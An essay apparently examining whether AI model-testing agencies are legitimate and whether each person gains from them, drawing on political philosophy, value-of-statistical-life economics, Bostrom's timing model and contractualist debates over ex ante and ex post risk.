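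People who refuse an unavoidable benefit still receive it, so everyone has a motive to refuse like the second Beth. Klosko therefore releases people from the duty only if their refusal is sincere and they can support it with strong arguments. He first asks how they would manage if refusing meant losing the benefit. A religious pacifist who sincerely replies that she would rather be invaded than have soldiers fight for her may be free of the duty.

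Elena finds this check easy, because without the tests she would live exactly as she does now. She thinks there is nothing to be protected from, but she still needs good arguments for that view. In 1987 Klosko thought that people who did not value something like physical security would usually have reasons so peculiar that they confirmed the general rule. Doubt about catastrophic AI risk isn't peculiar in that way, since some well-informed people share it. The agency could reasonably treat Elena as an exception if only a handful of people agreed with her, but it would be hard to keep presuming that everyone needs the protection if a third of the country agreed with her on reasonable grounds.

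### A good state and a right over one person

The American philosopher A. John Simmons raises a more general objection. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), he distinguishes justifying a state from showing that it is legitimate. We justify a state by showing that having it is better than having none and that it can operate without doing wrong. A state is legitimate with respect to a particular person if it has a right to rule her, which depends on their past dealings, above all on whether she has consented. A well-run testing agency might be very beneficial and still have no right to Elena's obedience.

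He also doubts that fair play can give an authority the right to rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons distinguishes receiving a benefit from accepting it. People can accept even an unavoidable benefit, but only if they take it willingly, think it worth the burdens, and know that it comes from other people's cooperation. He thinks few citizens do this, because most regard such benefits as something they buy from the government with their taxes. This describes the public's relation to AI testing quite well, since most people would never hear of the tests, let alone think of them as a joint enterprise with Ana.

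Simmons is a philosophical anarchist, which means he denies that people have a duty to obey a rule just because it is the law. He does not urge people to overthrow the state or break its laws, and he would agree that nobody may release a model that is likely to cause mass death. But suppose the agency mistakenly fails Daniel's model, and Daniel knows that the model is safe. A duty to obey the agency would give him a reason to wait, even though his duty not to endanger people does not. A regulator needs developers to have a duty to obey it, since every developer it stops is likely to think it has made a mistake.

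Klosko replies to Simmons that duties like this don't have to be voluntary. Simmons answers that Klosko's theory really relies on a disguised duty to help provide essential goods. David Estlund replies instead that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, the refusal has no effect, so the person is bound as if she had agreed. On this view, Elena would be bound if the danger were real. But critics ask why the danger wouldn't then bind her directly, with no need for consent.

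Other philosophers compare citizenship to family membership, which comes with duties that nobody chose. This explains why Elena owes obedience to her own state and not to a better-run one next door. But family duties seem to depend on an intimacy that 10 million strangers don't have.

The most promising reply for AI oversight comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people who cannot avoid living side by side have a duty to live under common laws. Daniel's firm imposes a risk on Elena, and she may impose one on others by sharing its model. They disagree about how large these risks are. If each acts on a private estimate, whoever thinks the risk is lowest determines how much danger everyone lives with. So they need a common standard, which the local legislature can set. This gives Daniel a reason to obey the legislature even when he is right about his own model.

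The usual objection to theories like Kant's is that they don't tie a person to one particular state. For ordinary crimes, living side by side mostly determines which state that is. But frontier models cross borders in seconds, so the people who can't avoid endangering one another may be spread across the world.

### Authority across borders

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for many countries without a world electorate. They argue that such a body should have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid committing serious injustices, and live up to its own stated goals and procedures. It should also provide a comparative benefit, meaning that its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. Finally,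 it has to give outsiders enough information to judge whether it meets these requirements and to challenge its aims.

If several countries set up an international body to test frontier models, comparative benefit would be a demanding requirement. The body would have to do better than no testing, and it would also struggle to meet the requirement if national agencies could achieve much more by sharing their results. But the requirement compares institutions, so it does not require that every person gain. Meeting it would also not be enough, because a body that prevented disasters while secretly letting developers grade their own tests would lack integrity.

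Eva Erman and Markus Furendal (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, raise similar concerns about AI. They argue that discussions of AI governance focus mostly on good and bad outcomes, and so risk overlooking procedure. They hold that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and that much existing global AI governance lacks features it would need to be legitimate. Their standard is more demanding than Buchanan and Keohane's, and harder to apply to a danger that may arrive before anyone has built the required democratic institutions. If the choice were between an effective testing body with weak democratic credentials and no body at all, Buchanan and Keohane's approach would at least allow a comparison.

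### Performance and authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the simplest form of the objection that benefiting people does not entitle an authority to rule them. They discuss automated systems that decide, for example, who gets a job interview, but the argument applies to any power. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they distinguish who may exercise power from how it is exercised and what it is for. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency can justify how a body exercises power, and preventing harm can justify what it uses that power for, but none of these shows that this particular body is entitled to decide.

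They ask the reader to imagine being much better with money than a friend who invests recklessly. You have no right to take over the friend's finances, however well you would manage them. Raz could agree, because the independence condition protects people's right to run their own affairs. The objection is stronger when other people are at risk. Suppose Daniel can tell that a rival's model is dangerous and the agency can't. The rival would act better by obeying Daniel, and it has no special claim to decide for itself whether to endanger the public. Yet it would be odd to say that this gives Daniel the right to give the rival orders. Nobody has put him in charge, though he may warn people and might be justified in doing more in an emergency.

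Abiri makes the same complaint about AI systems, arguing that treating a well-aligned system as legitimate "mistakes performance for authorization". He cites Stone and Mittelstadt, but his concern is perceived legitimacy, which they think can't settle the moral question. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He thinks the board can improve how Meta uses its power but can't justify Meta having it.

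Both papers are mainly about people who run automated systems. A public regulator starts with an advantage over them because a legislature can authorise it. A developer that tests its own models and decides when they are safe enough sets the level of danger for everyone else, though no electorate has authorised it to do so. Engel notes that German constitutional law requires a statute for any interference with freedom or property, and requires the officials who carry it out to owe their positions, through a chain of appointments, to Parliament. Under a rule like that, an agency could not give developers orders merely because it was good at testing.

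Stone and Mittelstadt consider several ways to authorise automated systems and are most hopeful about democracy, because it gives people equal influence over decisions on which they disagree. Legislators wouldn't have to decide technical questions. Parliament authorises insurers to sell policies and limits how they may do it, without setting anyone's premium. It could likewise decide which dangers AI tests must cover and who may hold back a model, and leave the design of the tests to specialists. Stone and Mittelstadt add that real democracies fall short of equal influence, so the legitimacy they confer is a matter of degree. A resident without a vote has a better complaint than Elena, who was outvoted, and so does someone abroad who depends on a model that the agency has withdrawn.

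Benefit still matters in this account, because Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a good enough purpose can make it permissible to use even illegitimate power, as when South Africa's apartheid regime enforced its law against murder. If only an unauthorised body could stop the release of a model that could cause an epidemic, it could be right for that body to act, but the question of who should hold that power would still need an answer afterwards.

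In ordinary times, legislators' reason for creating and keeping an agency is that it benefits people. Buchanan and Keohane make such benefit a condition of legitimacy for global bodies, and Raz would deny authority to any agency whose subjects did no better by following it. The benefit need not go to each person separately, but neither the benefit nor the vote can replace the other. If an agency had a flawless statute but useless tests, it would be taking $50 a year from Carla for nothing, and Parliament ought to close it.

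## How much does one person gain when oversight lowers a widely shared risk?

If an AI agency's tests work, Carla's $50 a year buys her a slightly lower chance of dying in a disaster. Economists have a standard way to compare small cuts in risk with money, so they can say fairly exactly when a person gains from such a rule.

### Putting a price on a small cut in risk

For one person, the net gain from a rule that lowers the risk of death is:

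Net gain = V × Σ (dₜ × sₜ × rₜ) − C

The sum covers every year in which the rule has an effect. For each year t, rₜ is how much the rule cuts her risk of dying, and sₜ is the chance that she is still alive to benefit. The discount factor dₜ makes later benefits count for less. At a discount rate of 3%, it equals 1/1.03ᵗ. C is the present value of her expected payments under the rule, calculated at the same discount rate.

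V is the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small cuts in their risk of death. Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to measure it in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Researchers can ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of dying this year, often by 1 in 10,000. Or they can look at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they get for dangerous work. If people pay $1,000 on average for a cut of 1 in 10,000, V is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. V applies only to small risks, so it doesn't measure how much money someone would accept in exchange for certain death.

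If the protection arrives in the same year as the $50 payment, discounting and survival affect both equally, so they cancel out. With V at $10 million, an adult breaks even when the rule cuts her yearly risk of death by 5 in a million, because $10 million × 0.000005 = $50. Among 10 million adults, that means averting 50 deaths a year.

These 50 deaths are an average over many years in which nothing happens. Suppose again that the tests cut the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the epidemic would kill 1% of the population, each adult's risk falls by 5 in a million and the rule just breaks even. If it would kill half the population, the cut is 250 in a million, which is worth $2,500 a year to each adult. (The formula ignores whether the deaths come one at a time or all at once, which many people think matters.)

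V also differs between people. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, values the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at $10 million if she has 40 years left and $7.5 million if she has 30, or $250,000 per remaining year. If Carla has four years left, her V is $1 million, and she breaks even only if the tests cut her risk by 50 in a million. The invented figures for Ana, Ben and Carla fit this scale fairly well. If the tests cut everyone's yearly risk by 10 in a million, Ana's $150 of protection implies a V of $15 million, Ben's $70 implies $7 million and Carla's $10 implies $1 million. An agency that used a V of $10 million for everyone would value Carla's protection at $100 and conclude that she gains $50, although by her own valuation she loses $40.

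When the protection comes later, a person needs a much larger cut in risk to break even. Suppose adults pay $50 now for a cut in risk 40 years from now. Discounting at 3% divides the value of the benefit by about 3.26, and an even chance of still being alive then halves what remains. The cut a person needs to break even is therefore about 6.5 times as large as for immediate protection, or 33 in a million. The table shows the same calculation for three people, with V at $10 million for each and rough guesses at their chances of survival.

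| | Chance of being alive in 40 years | Cut in risk that justifies $50 now |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, aged 30 | 80% | 20 in a million |
| Ben, aged 55 | 10% | 163 in a million |
| Carla, aged 88 | 0% | No cut is large enough |

### A large benefit in very small shares

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in 1981 that a measure can do a great deal for a population while offering little to each person who takes part. He called this the prevention paradox. When Britain introduced mass immunisation against diphtheria, doctors had to immunise about 600 children to save one life. Rose also calculated that if men ate differently every day for 40 years to lower their cholesterol by 10%, about one in 50 could expect to avoid a heart attack by the age of 55, and the other 49 would perhaps gain nothing.

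AI testing could easily have worse odds of saving any one person. Cutting each adult's risk of death by 5 in a million a year adds up to about 1 in 4,000 over 50 years. In that time each adult pays $2,500, and for 3,999 out of 4,000 of them the tests make no difference to whether they live or die.

People may still gain from the rule, because a small benefit can exceed an even smaller cost. Most parents, for example, would accept an injection for a 1 in 600 chance of saving their child's life. But a small benefit leaves little room for error. If the tests cost $150 a year instead of $50, a person with a V of $10 million needs three times the protection to break even. Rose also thought that better health was a weak motive for changing habits, because a person's next year will probably be much the same either way, and he expected social approval to motivate people more.

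### Gaining from a rule and gaining by obeying it

Suppose the rule benefits Ana by $100 a year after she has paid her $50. If everyone else paid and she didn't, she would benefit by nearly $150, because her payment is one ten-millionth of the total and withholding it would reduce her protection by only about $0.000015 a year. Even if the tests were worth $150,000 a year to her, her $50 would buy her only 1.5 cents' worth of protection.

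The economist Mancur Olson made this the basis of his theory of groups in 1965. He argued that self-interested members of a large group will not contribute to a shared good, even if all of them want it, unless they are compelled to or receive some private reward. He expected small groups to do better, since each member gets a larger share of the benefit and may find it worth providing some of the good alone. By this reasoning, a handful of frontier developers could agree on common tests more easily than 10 million adults could organise a voluntary fund, though each developer would still be tempted to skip its own tests.

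Showing that everyone gains from a rule doesn't give anyone a selfish reason to comply, so governments usually add penalties. If a developer can save $100 million by skipping required tests, and inspectors catch half of those who do, the fine has to exceed $200 million before complying is cheaper on average. The developer then complies to avoid the fine, whether or not it believes testing is beneficial.

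Shulman and Thornley see the same difficulty in getting a rule adopted. Many people would benefit from a safer world, but someone who works for one bears much of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit. They think politicians and regulators also have little incentive to push for it. They propose that people who are willing to make sacrifices for others do the campaigning. So although they argue for more spending on the basis of self-interest, they don't expect self-interest to get the policy enacted.

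### How much a selfish person should want to spend

Free riding explains why people might not pay voluntarily for protection they want. Two calculations suggest that they should want a lot of it.

Jones asks how much people who cared only about themselves should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. If V is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, spreading that sum over the intervening years would mean spending 5–10% of income annually. This calculation assumes the spending works perfectly, so Jones also builds a model in which it is less effective.

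In the model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which a catastrophe may happen. The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a total of one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety each year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

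Nobody knows the right values for most of these inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen ones. The initial risk varied from 0% to 2%, and the removable share of it from 0% to 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but zero in a third of them.

Those results come from cases in which the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it. In the main version of the model, the first dollar of spending buys roughly $3 worth of safety, by Jones's approximation. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same dollar buys only about 30 cents' worth, and the recommended spending falls from about a sixth of national income to zero. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

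Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get similarly high figures from a different model. They find that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the probability of doom is around 1%, the very bottom of the range among AI experts. But that figure is for removing the risk entirely, and real oversight would remove only some of it.

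Shulman and Thornley apply the ordinary cost-benefit methods of US regulators to a programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From published estimates, they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

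They expect their programme to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Their calculation deliberately uses assumptions unfavourable to the programme. It uses the lowest official V, $7 million, and the highest official discount rate, 7%, and puts all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. The benefits still come to $646 billion, of which about 80%, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. Divided among 330 million people, the cost is about $1,210 each and the benefit to people alive today is about $1,570 each. With the assumptions they find more reasonable, the total benefit is over 20 times the cost.

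The figure of 0.1 percentage points is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They ask readers to imagine a great many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may well be. But on their cautious assumptions, Americans now alive would lose on average if the true proportion were below about 1 in 1,300.

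AI safety and governance account for only a small part of the programme's cost, up to $10 billion, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. On the same cautious assumptions, the benefits to Americans now alive would cover that $10 billion if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 52,000. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to fund safety research, but it is less useful for judging a rule that makes developers test their models, because most of the costs of such a rule fall outside the government's budget.

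Both calculations concern averages. Jones models one typical person who decides for everyone, so his model includes no 88-year-olds and no free riders. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would accept a policy based on cost-benefit analysis because it tends not to cost people much more than it is in their own interests to pay. That may be true of most Americans, but if the protection comes at the end of the decade, Carla would pay $1,210 for something she would probably not live to receive. So their calculation supports the claim that people gain in total, but not the claim that everyone gains.

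A country's share of the benefit also depends on its population. Shulman and Thornley imagine a programme that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points. The programme would cost the United States more than it was worth to Americans, but it would be worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost. A country of 10 million adults gets a much smaller share of the benefit of any global measure than the United States does, so it has even more reason to wait for others to pay.

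### When waiting also costs lives

Jones assumes that society can buy safety without slowing AI down. A testing rule may delay a model's release, and people who expect a great deal from AI could lose more from the delay than from the $50.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when superintelligence would be best for people alive now, leaving future generations aside. He assumes that a successful launch would bring treatments that reverse ageing. The average person has about 40 years left. If everyone permanently had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose launching superintelligence has probability x of killing everyone immediately. Life expectancy is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if x is below 97%.

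That result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. In the simple model, even a small chance of an enormously long life can be worth more than the life one has. But Bostrom notes that few people would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then lets people delay the launch while safety research reduces the danger, though about one person in 40 dies each year they wait. In its tables, the best delay depends on the initial danger. If research lowers the danger by 10% a year and people discount the future at 3%, they should launch immediately when the danger starts at 5%, wait 2.6 years when it starts at 20%, and wait 11.3 years when it starts at 50%. If the danger is 50% and research makes no progress,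 they should never launch.

Bostrom acknowledges that these averages hide conflicts of interest. Other things being equal, people who are old, ill or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. Suppose the testing rule delays the launch by six months, and Carla has a 6% chance of dying in that time while Ana has a 0.05% chance. If Carla cares only about how long she lives, she gains from the delay only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 6 percentage points. For Ana, less than 0.05 points would be enough. Carla was already $40 a year worse off under the testing rule, and if Bostrom's assumptions are right, she could also lose centuries of life because of the delay.

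This argument is compatible with testing. In one of Bostrom's models, developers test a system repeatedly as they make it safer, launch soon if it passes and keep working if it fails. Testing makes people better off on average in this model, even though the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% danger from a 20% one. He also thinks a short pause is most useful once researchers have the finished system to examine. A rule requiring a few months of testing before release fits his argument much better than one delaying development for years.

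He warns that delays can backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful countries or giving developers a lot of paperwork that doesn't improve safety. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, though he suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to slow down before full deployment.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent. He is 58 and worries that the race towards superintelligence will kill him before he is 65, so he too is thinking partly about his own survival, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic complained that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and has almost no relevance for policy. Bostrom replied that he does not think only the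 interests of existing people matter, but that it is useful to study one part of a complicated question at a time.

His narrow focus is useful here because a justification based on individual benefit has the same focus. A minister who defends testing by its benefit to each person cannot object when someone who is dying decides that a faster launch would be better for her.

### Discounting and the alternative to the rule

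Even if nobody reverses ageing, AI may save lives in other ways, and oversight would delay those benefits. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that people who worry about superintelligence neglect such benefits. AI could help monitor infectious diseases, cut carbon emissions and speed up medical research, and so reduce other threats to human survival. CEPS wants policymakers to compare each proposed measure with what would happen without it, and to discount future effects. It accuses longtermists, who give priority to the far future, of setting the discount rate at zero and caring only about avoiding the worst case.

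That accusation does not apply to the calculations above. Shulman and Thornley discount at 7% and get a positive result for people alive today. Jones discounts at about 1% a year and gives future generations no weight in his main results. CEPS was writing about dangers in "the very far future", whereas Jones assumes the danger arrives in about ten years. Discounting at 3% a year over ten years removes only about a quarter of a benefit's value.

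Discounting matters much more when the danger is distant. A person who pays $50 now and has an even chance of being alive in 40 years needs a cut in risk of 10 in a million to break even at a discount rate of zero, 33 in a million at 3%, and 150 in a million at 7%. People who agree on every fact about a long-term risk can therefore disagree about whether the same person gains, because they use different discount rates.

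CEPS says discounting also allows for the chance that a future harm never happens. This can lead to double counting. If a disaster has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the cut in risk, rₜ, is already small because the disaster is unlikely. Raising the discount rate for the same reason would reduce the benefit a second time.

A proper comparison must also include the benefits that oversight delays and the testing that other countries already do. Suppose the tests cut each adult's yearly risk of death by 10 in a million, but delay medical AI that would have cut it by 4 in a million. The net cut is 6 in a million, which is worth $60 to someone with a V of $10 million. If the tests cost her $50, she still gains $10. If the medical AI would have cut her risk by 6 in a million, the tests are worth only $40 to her and she loses $10. If the United States already tests every frontier model thoroughly,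 a smaller country's tests protect its citizens only against risks that the American tests miss.

### Whose estimate of the risk?

The reduction in risk from oversight is the hardest number to estimate, and it can determine whether a person gains or loses. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Shulman and Thornley caution that answers to an earlier survey of this kind varied implausibly with slight changes in wording. Yet in Jones's model, heavy spending is justified when the risk is 1% and none is justified when it is 0.1%, and opinion surveys can hardly establish which figure is closer to the truth.

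Uncertainty is not in itself a reason to do nothing. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the tests achieve nothing and a 10% chance that they cut everyone's yearly risk by 100 in a million. The average cut is 10 in a million, which is worth $100 a year to someone with a V of $10 million. She gains from paying $50, although the money is probably wasted. (Jones's average of 8.1% of GDP answers a different question. Each of his simulations finds the best level of spending as if people knew how large the risk was, but a government has to choose one level without knowing.)

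But Elena, who thinks the danger is science fiction, might put the chance that the tests achieve anything at 1%. The same calculation then gives her protection worth $10 for her $50. If Ana puts the chance at 10%, the protection is worth $100 to her. A government can reasonably choose one estimate for the whole country, as it does when it sets safety standards for bridges, but it can't use that estimate to show Elena that she is better off by her own.

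Experience will not settle the disagreement soon, either. If the tests halve the chance of an epidemic, as assumed earlier, the chance of going 20 years without one is about 99% with the tests and 98% without them. After 20 years without an epidemic, Elena would have almost no more reason to believe that the tests work than she has now.

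## Can a test of individual benefit register shared catastrophe and people not yet born?

Even if everyone agreed on how much AI testing cuts each person's risk of death, a calculation of each person's gains and losses would not show whether people die one by one or all together, and it would leave out anyone not yet born. Moral philosophers have a more careful way of justifying rules to individuals, and they have tried it on both problems.

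### The strongest single complaint

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. He called this theory contractualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that each person may object to a principle only on her own behalf, and a reasonable person drops her objection if every alternative would burden someone else more heavily. Contractualists compare these objections, called complaints, one at a time instead of adding them up, and choose the principle whose strongest complaint is weakest.

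This test is easier to pass than a requirement that everyone gain. Carla loses $40 a year under the testing rule, but Ana would lose $100 without it, so Ana has the stronger complaint and the rule passes. However, the test compares effects on people's lives, not dollar amounts, so the result could change if $40 matters more to Carla than $100 does to Ana. Scanlon did not write about AI, so this is an inference from his theory.

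The individual-benefit test is still the strictest test that can give an answer when every option leaves somebody worse off, because no number of small gains can outweigh one person's larger loss. Suppose the cost of testing closes Daniel's firm, and he loses the $200,000 he invested in it. The other adults may gain hundreds of millions of dollars in total, but if none of them gains more than $100, Daniel has the strongest complaint and the rule fails the test. The government can fix this by compensating him, which costs each adult two cents.

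Refusing to add up complaints has an intuitive basis. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a bystander who can stop a train from running over an unconscious man, but only by making the passengers late. She ought to stop it however many passengers there are, because each passenger suffers only their own delay, which is not as bad for them as death is for the man.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought this refusal could lead to absurd results. Suppose Blue and a million other people will die at 30. We can either let Blue live to 70 or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue's claim to the longer life is stronger than anyone else's claim to five more years, so contractualism favours helping Blue alone. Some philosophers respond by adding up complaints that are nearly as serious as the competing one. Saving ten people from quadriplegia could then take priority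 over saving one from death, but preventing any number of people from arriving late could not.

### Judging before or after the event

Most regulation deals with risks, so contractualists have to decide whether a person's complaint against a policy should be about her prospects before anyone knows what will happen (the ex ante reading) or about what the policy ends up doing to her (the ex post reading).

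Johann Frick defends the ex ante reading in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of dying. If a doctor were treating only one child, Ann, and rated life with a paralysed leg at 8 out of 10, the risky vaccine would be better for her because its expected value is 9.99. The same is true of every other child. Frick therefore chooses the risky vaccine, because we can tell each child that we did what was best for her.

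But about 1,000 children will die, and at least one death is practically certain. On the ex post reading, a dead child's complaint is much stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg, so we should choose the vaccine that saves everyone. The main objection to the ex ante reading is that it can permit deaths that are almost certain to happen, as long as nobody knows who will die. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante reading cannot explain why society owes compensation to the victims of a risk it was right to take.

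The ex post reading has the opposite problem. It threatens to forbid almost every useful activity, because in a large population almost every one eventually kills someone. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a careful driver accidentally kills Bob, who is out walking his dog. In hindsight, Bob would have been better off in a city without cars, and his death outweighs the inconvenience to any one person of living without them. Similarly, an AI system that saved everyone an hour a week would fail the test if it were bound to cause one fatal accident in twenty years.

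*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualism. Most public policy becomes hard to justify if people may object to actual outcomes, but if they may object only to their prospects, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis. The two coincide when everyone has the same risks and costs, because a rule that benefits each of 10 million identical people also has a positive total benefit.

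People can differ in how much they gain from a practice that puts them at risk. Jeb, an Amish farmer, wants nothing to do with air travel but lives under a flight path, where falling debris might kill him. He has a complaint even before any debris falls. Contractualists can reply that Jeb benefits from living in a society where people may pursue their own way of life, much as Klosko counts the benefits of all state services together. Jeb's position also suggests an argument for AI oversight. Someone who never uses frontier AI bears some of the risk and gets little in return, so she has a stronger complaint against an untested model than a daily user does.

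Scanlon preferred the ex post reading in 1998 but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article. Others combine the two readings. Suikkanen, for example, counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with.

### Known and unknown victims

Frick's approach gives priority to victims we can identify. In another version of his example, a third vaccine cures 999,000 children completely but does nothing for 1,000 children with a known genetic trait. Each of those 1,000 children is certain to die, so Frick prefers even the vaccine that paralyses a leg.

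Rüger imagines that doctors have tested every child for the trait but then lost the results. The same number will die, and for the same reason, but each child's chance of dying is again 1 in 1,000 as far as anyone can tell. On Frick's view the vaccine is now acceptable, but Rüger finds it hard to believe that losing the results could make it so.

In one of Rüger's cases, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one weaker than the rest. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with permanent scars that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante reading of contractualism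 then requires you to let Zeta die, even though the only difference is that you can't see who is in the weak box.

An AI regulator could face a similar problem. Suppose a diagnostic system is slightly better than a doctor for nearly all of 10 million patients but will fatally misdiagnose 1,000 who have a rare trait. If the regulator knows who those patients are, each has an overwhelming complaint. If it doesn't, everyone has a 1 in 10,000 risk and the system may pass, so the regulator could make the system acceptable by not looking. Frick partly answers this by saying that we may rely on people's ignorance only if finding out more would cost more than we can justify. A regulator that skipped a cheap test could not use his argument. But if the test were very expensive, the 1,000 patients would have no complaint about the system's approval, even though it led to their deaths.

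Still, many people think it matters whether we know who the victim is. The philosopher Frances Kamm compares two policies for ambulances. One lets them speed to hospital even though this kills one pedestrian for every five patients it saves. The other forbids a driver to brake for a pedestrian in front of her if the delay would kill the five patients inside. Many people accept the first and reject the second. But the policies differ in more than what we know about the victim, because a driver who doesn't brake runs over somebody she can see. An agency setting a testing rule is much like a city setting a speed limit for ambulances, so this example gives it little reason to favour known victims.

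Giving priority to known victims can mean saving far fewer lives. Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay either to treat ten dying patients or to fund AI security research. The research would cut the risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from 10 in 10 million to 5 in 10 million. On average it would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment. But the treatment raises each patient's chance of survival by nearly 100 percentage points, which makes each patient's complaint about two million times as strong as that of anyone in the country. Contractualism therefore implies that Arthur should treat the patients.

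Curran thinks the answer is the same even if similar complaints can add up. If a child were choking on the far side of a slightly dangerous road, you would have to cross and help, so your tiny risk of death is too small to weigh against the child's much larger one. The conflict resembles Rose's prevention paradox, which John (2014) describes in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* as a tension between saving the greater number and saving the people most at risk. He thinks the ex ante reading captures our intuitions in many such cases but may not fit all of them.

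### A thousand deaths or a small chance of ten million

The harms discussed so far mostly affect people separately. Now compare two AI systems in a country of 10 million people. System A will kill 1,000 people chosen at random. System B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average number of deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 |
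| Chance that anyone dies | 100% | 0.01% |
| Greatest possible number of deaths | 1,000 | 10 million |

A test of each person's own risk gives the same result for both of these systems. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, protection from either system is worth $1,000 to each person.

Someone who thinks B is worse could point out that A leaves 9,999,000 people to carry on, while B could leave no one to finish what the dead had begun or to have children. Part of this loss matters to people now alive. Ana may want somebody in her family to survive. If she has a family of four, the chance that all of them die is 1 in 10,000 under B and about 1 in 10 million billion under A. But A is roughly four times as likely to kill at least one of them, and Ana may dread outliving her child more than anything. A test that counts people's concern for others can therefore distinguish A from B, but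 some people will prefer A and others B.

The test also registers disasters that leave survivors. Suppose another system has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing half the population. Each person's risk of death is again 1 in 10,000, but each also has a 1 in 10,000 risk of surviving in a ruined country, so their prospects are worse than under A. The only reason B avoids this objection is that it would leave no survivors.

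A serious argument supports the view that B is no worse than A. Death is just as bad for the person who dies whether others die with her or not. If the 10 million people each care only about their own survival and are indifferent between A and B, a government that prefers A is not acting for any of them. Now suppose engineers reduce the chance that B kills everyone by 1%. Everyone then faces a lower risk under B than under A, and the average number of deaths under B falls to 990. A government that still chose A would be acting against everyone's interests, and ten more people would die on average.

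This argument is convincing if only the prospects of people now alive matter. A person who thinks B is worse because it could end the country's future will reject that assumption, and may accept ten more deaths to avoid that possibility. But the argument does show that she can't defend her choice by saying it benefits each individual.

The ex post reading doesn't help her either, because it makes A look worse than B. Some philosophers discount ex post complaints by how unlikely it is that anyone will suffer the harm. This lets the theory permit a new flight path over an island with a single inhabitant, but not driving in a large city, where somebody is almost certain to die. Under A, 1,000 people are certain to die, so each has a full complaint. Under B, there are 10 million potential complaints, each discounted by 99.99%. Curran argues that for this reason even the ex post reading gives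 people only weak claims to protection from AI catastrophes and other all-or-nothing risks, where protection may save many lives on average but will probably save no one.

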